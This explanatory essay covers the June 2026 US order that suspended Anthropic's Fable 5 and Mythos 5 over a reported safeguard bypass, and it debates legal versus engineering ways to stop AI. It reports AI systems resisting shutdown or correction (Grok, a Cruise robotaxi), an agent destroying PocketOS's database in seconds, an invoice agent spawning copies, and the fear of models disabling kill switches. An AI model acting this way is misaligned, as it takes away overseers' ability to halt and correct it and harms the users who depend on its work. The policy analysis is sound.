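The US government stopped two AI models in June 2026 without any law written for the purpose. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. The order was an export control, the kind of rule governments use to keep sensitive technology from other countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent it.

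Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. A company that could check nationality could have cut off fewer users, although checking the passport of everyone who uses a chatbot would have its own drawbacks.

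In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over such narrow findings would halt nearly all new releases.

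Outsiders can't judge this dispute properly because the government has not published the order or a specific finding, and most of what is known about the evidence comes from Anthropic. The company's account also became somewhat less reassuring. On 12 June it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. On 30 June it added that the model had written the exploit demonstration described earlier.

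A government may reasonably act on incomplete evidence. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, and few people now think it acted too soon. The June order was flawed because its scope did not match the stated danger. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, with some safeguards already removed, so a way around Fable's safeguards was little evidence of the risk from Mythos.

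Access began to return on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is surprising because an executive order signed ten days before the withdrawal stated that its section on advanced models authorised no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

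It was sensible to repair the fault, test the repair and then restore access gradually, but the two sides had to improvise this process. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first measure. The scale is voluntary and does not bind the government.

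This case would probably not have counted as a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act, because nobody had died, Anthropic knew of no harmful result, and the model had not resisted anyone. A government that wanted to act early would still have to use export controls or persuasion. OpenAI, for example, delayed GPT-5.6 that summer at the government's request.

### Missing authority or missing engineering?

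Perez argues that stopping AI is mainly an institutional problem, and the June withdrawal supports this view. Turning the models off was easy, but it was hard to settle who could order it, on what evidence, for whom and until when. OpenAI's staff could also have stopped their agents on 27 June, but decided not to. The 340 incidents in which someone had a way to stop the system but did not use it also point to problems with people and organisations rather than missing technology.

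Agents make the institutional problem harder because different companies may control the parts that have to stop. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. A halt in one place can leave work running elsewhere, as with the invoice assistant's extra copies and scheduled payments. No law in force requires the companies to coordinate a stop, and none covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

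The case for engineering is that a legal power to stop a system is useless without a mechanism to carry it out. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* makes this objection to Lieu's proposal, noting that models may copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch. The incident record contains little evidence of such resistance so far. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. A Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and a version of the chatbot Grok resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. But Perez's data end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and include few capable software agents.

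The speed of some harms is a stronger reason to think that engineering is missing. COMPAS influenced sentences for years, which gave courts and agencies time to intervene. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, and no official could have issued an order in that time. Perez's claim therefore seems right for harms that build up slowly, such as biased scoring, but wrong about what would have saved PocketOS or the Tesla driver.

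The law can still help prevent fast harms by requiring companies to install protection in advance, as Parliament did with train brakes in 1889. Programmers can already delay an agent's deletions, and Perez proposes requiring such delays for selected actions, except where waiting would be dangerous. Some of the technology for driverless cars and robots still has to be invented, and setting a legal deadline won't produce it.

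Some researchers want to build the stop into processors. A chip would run only while it held an authorisation that the manufacturer or a regulator renewed periodically, so a system would stop by default if the authorisation lapsed. This has the same drawback as smaller fail-closed gates. If the office that renews the authorisations went offline for a week, everyone who depends on those chips, including hospitals and banks, could lose their AI systems.
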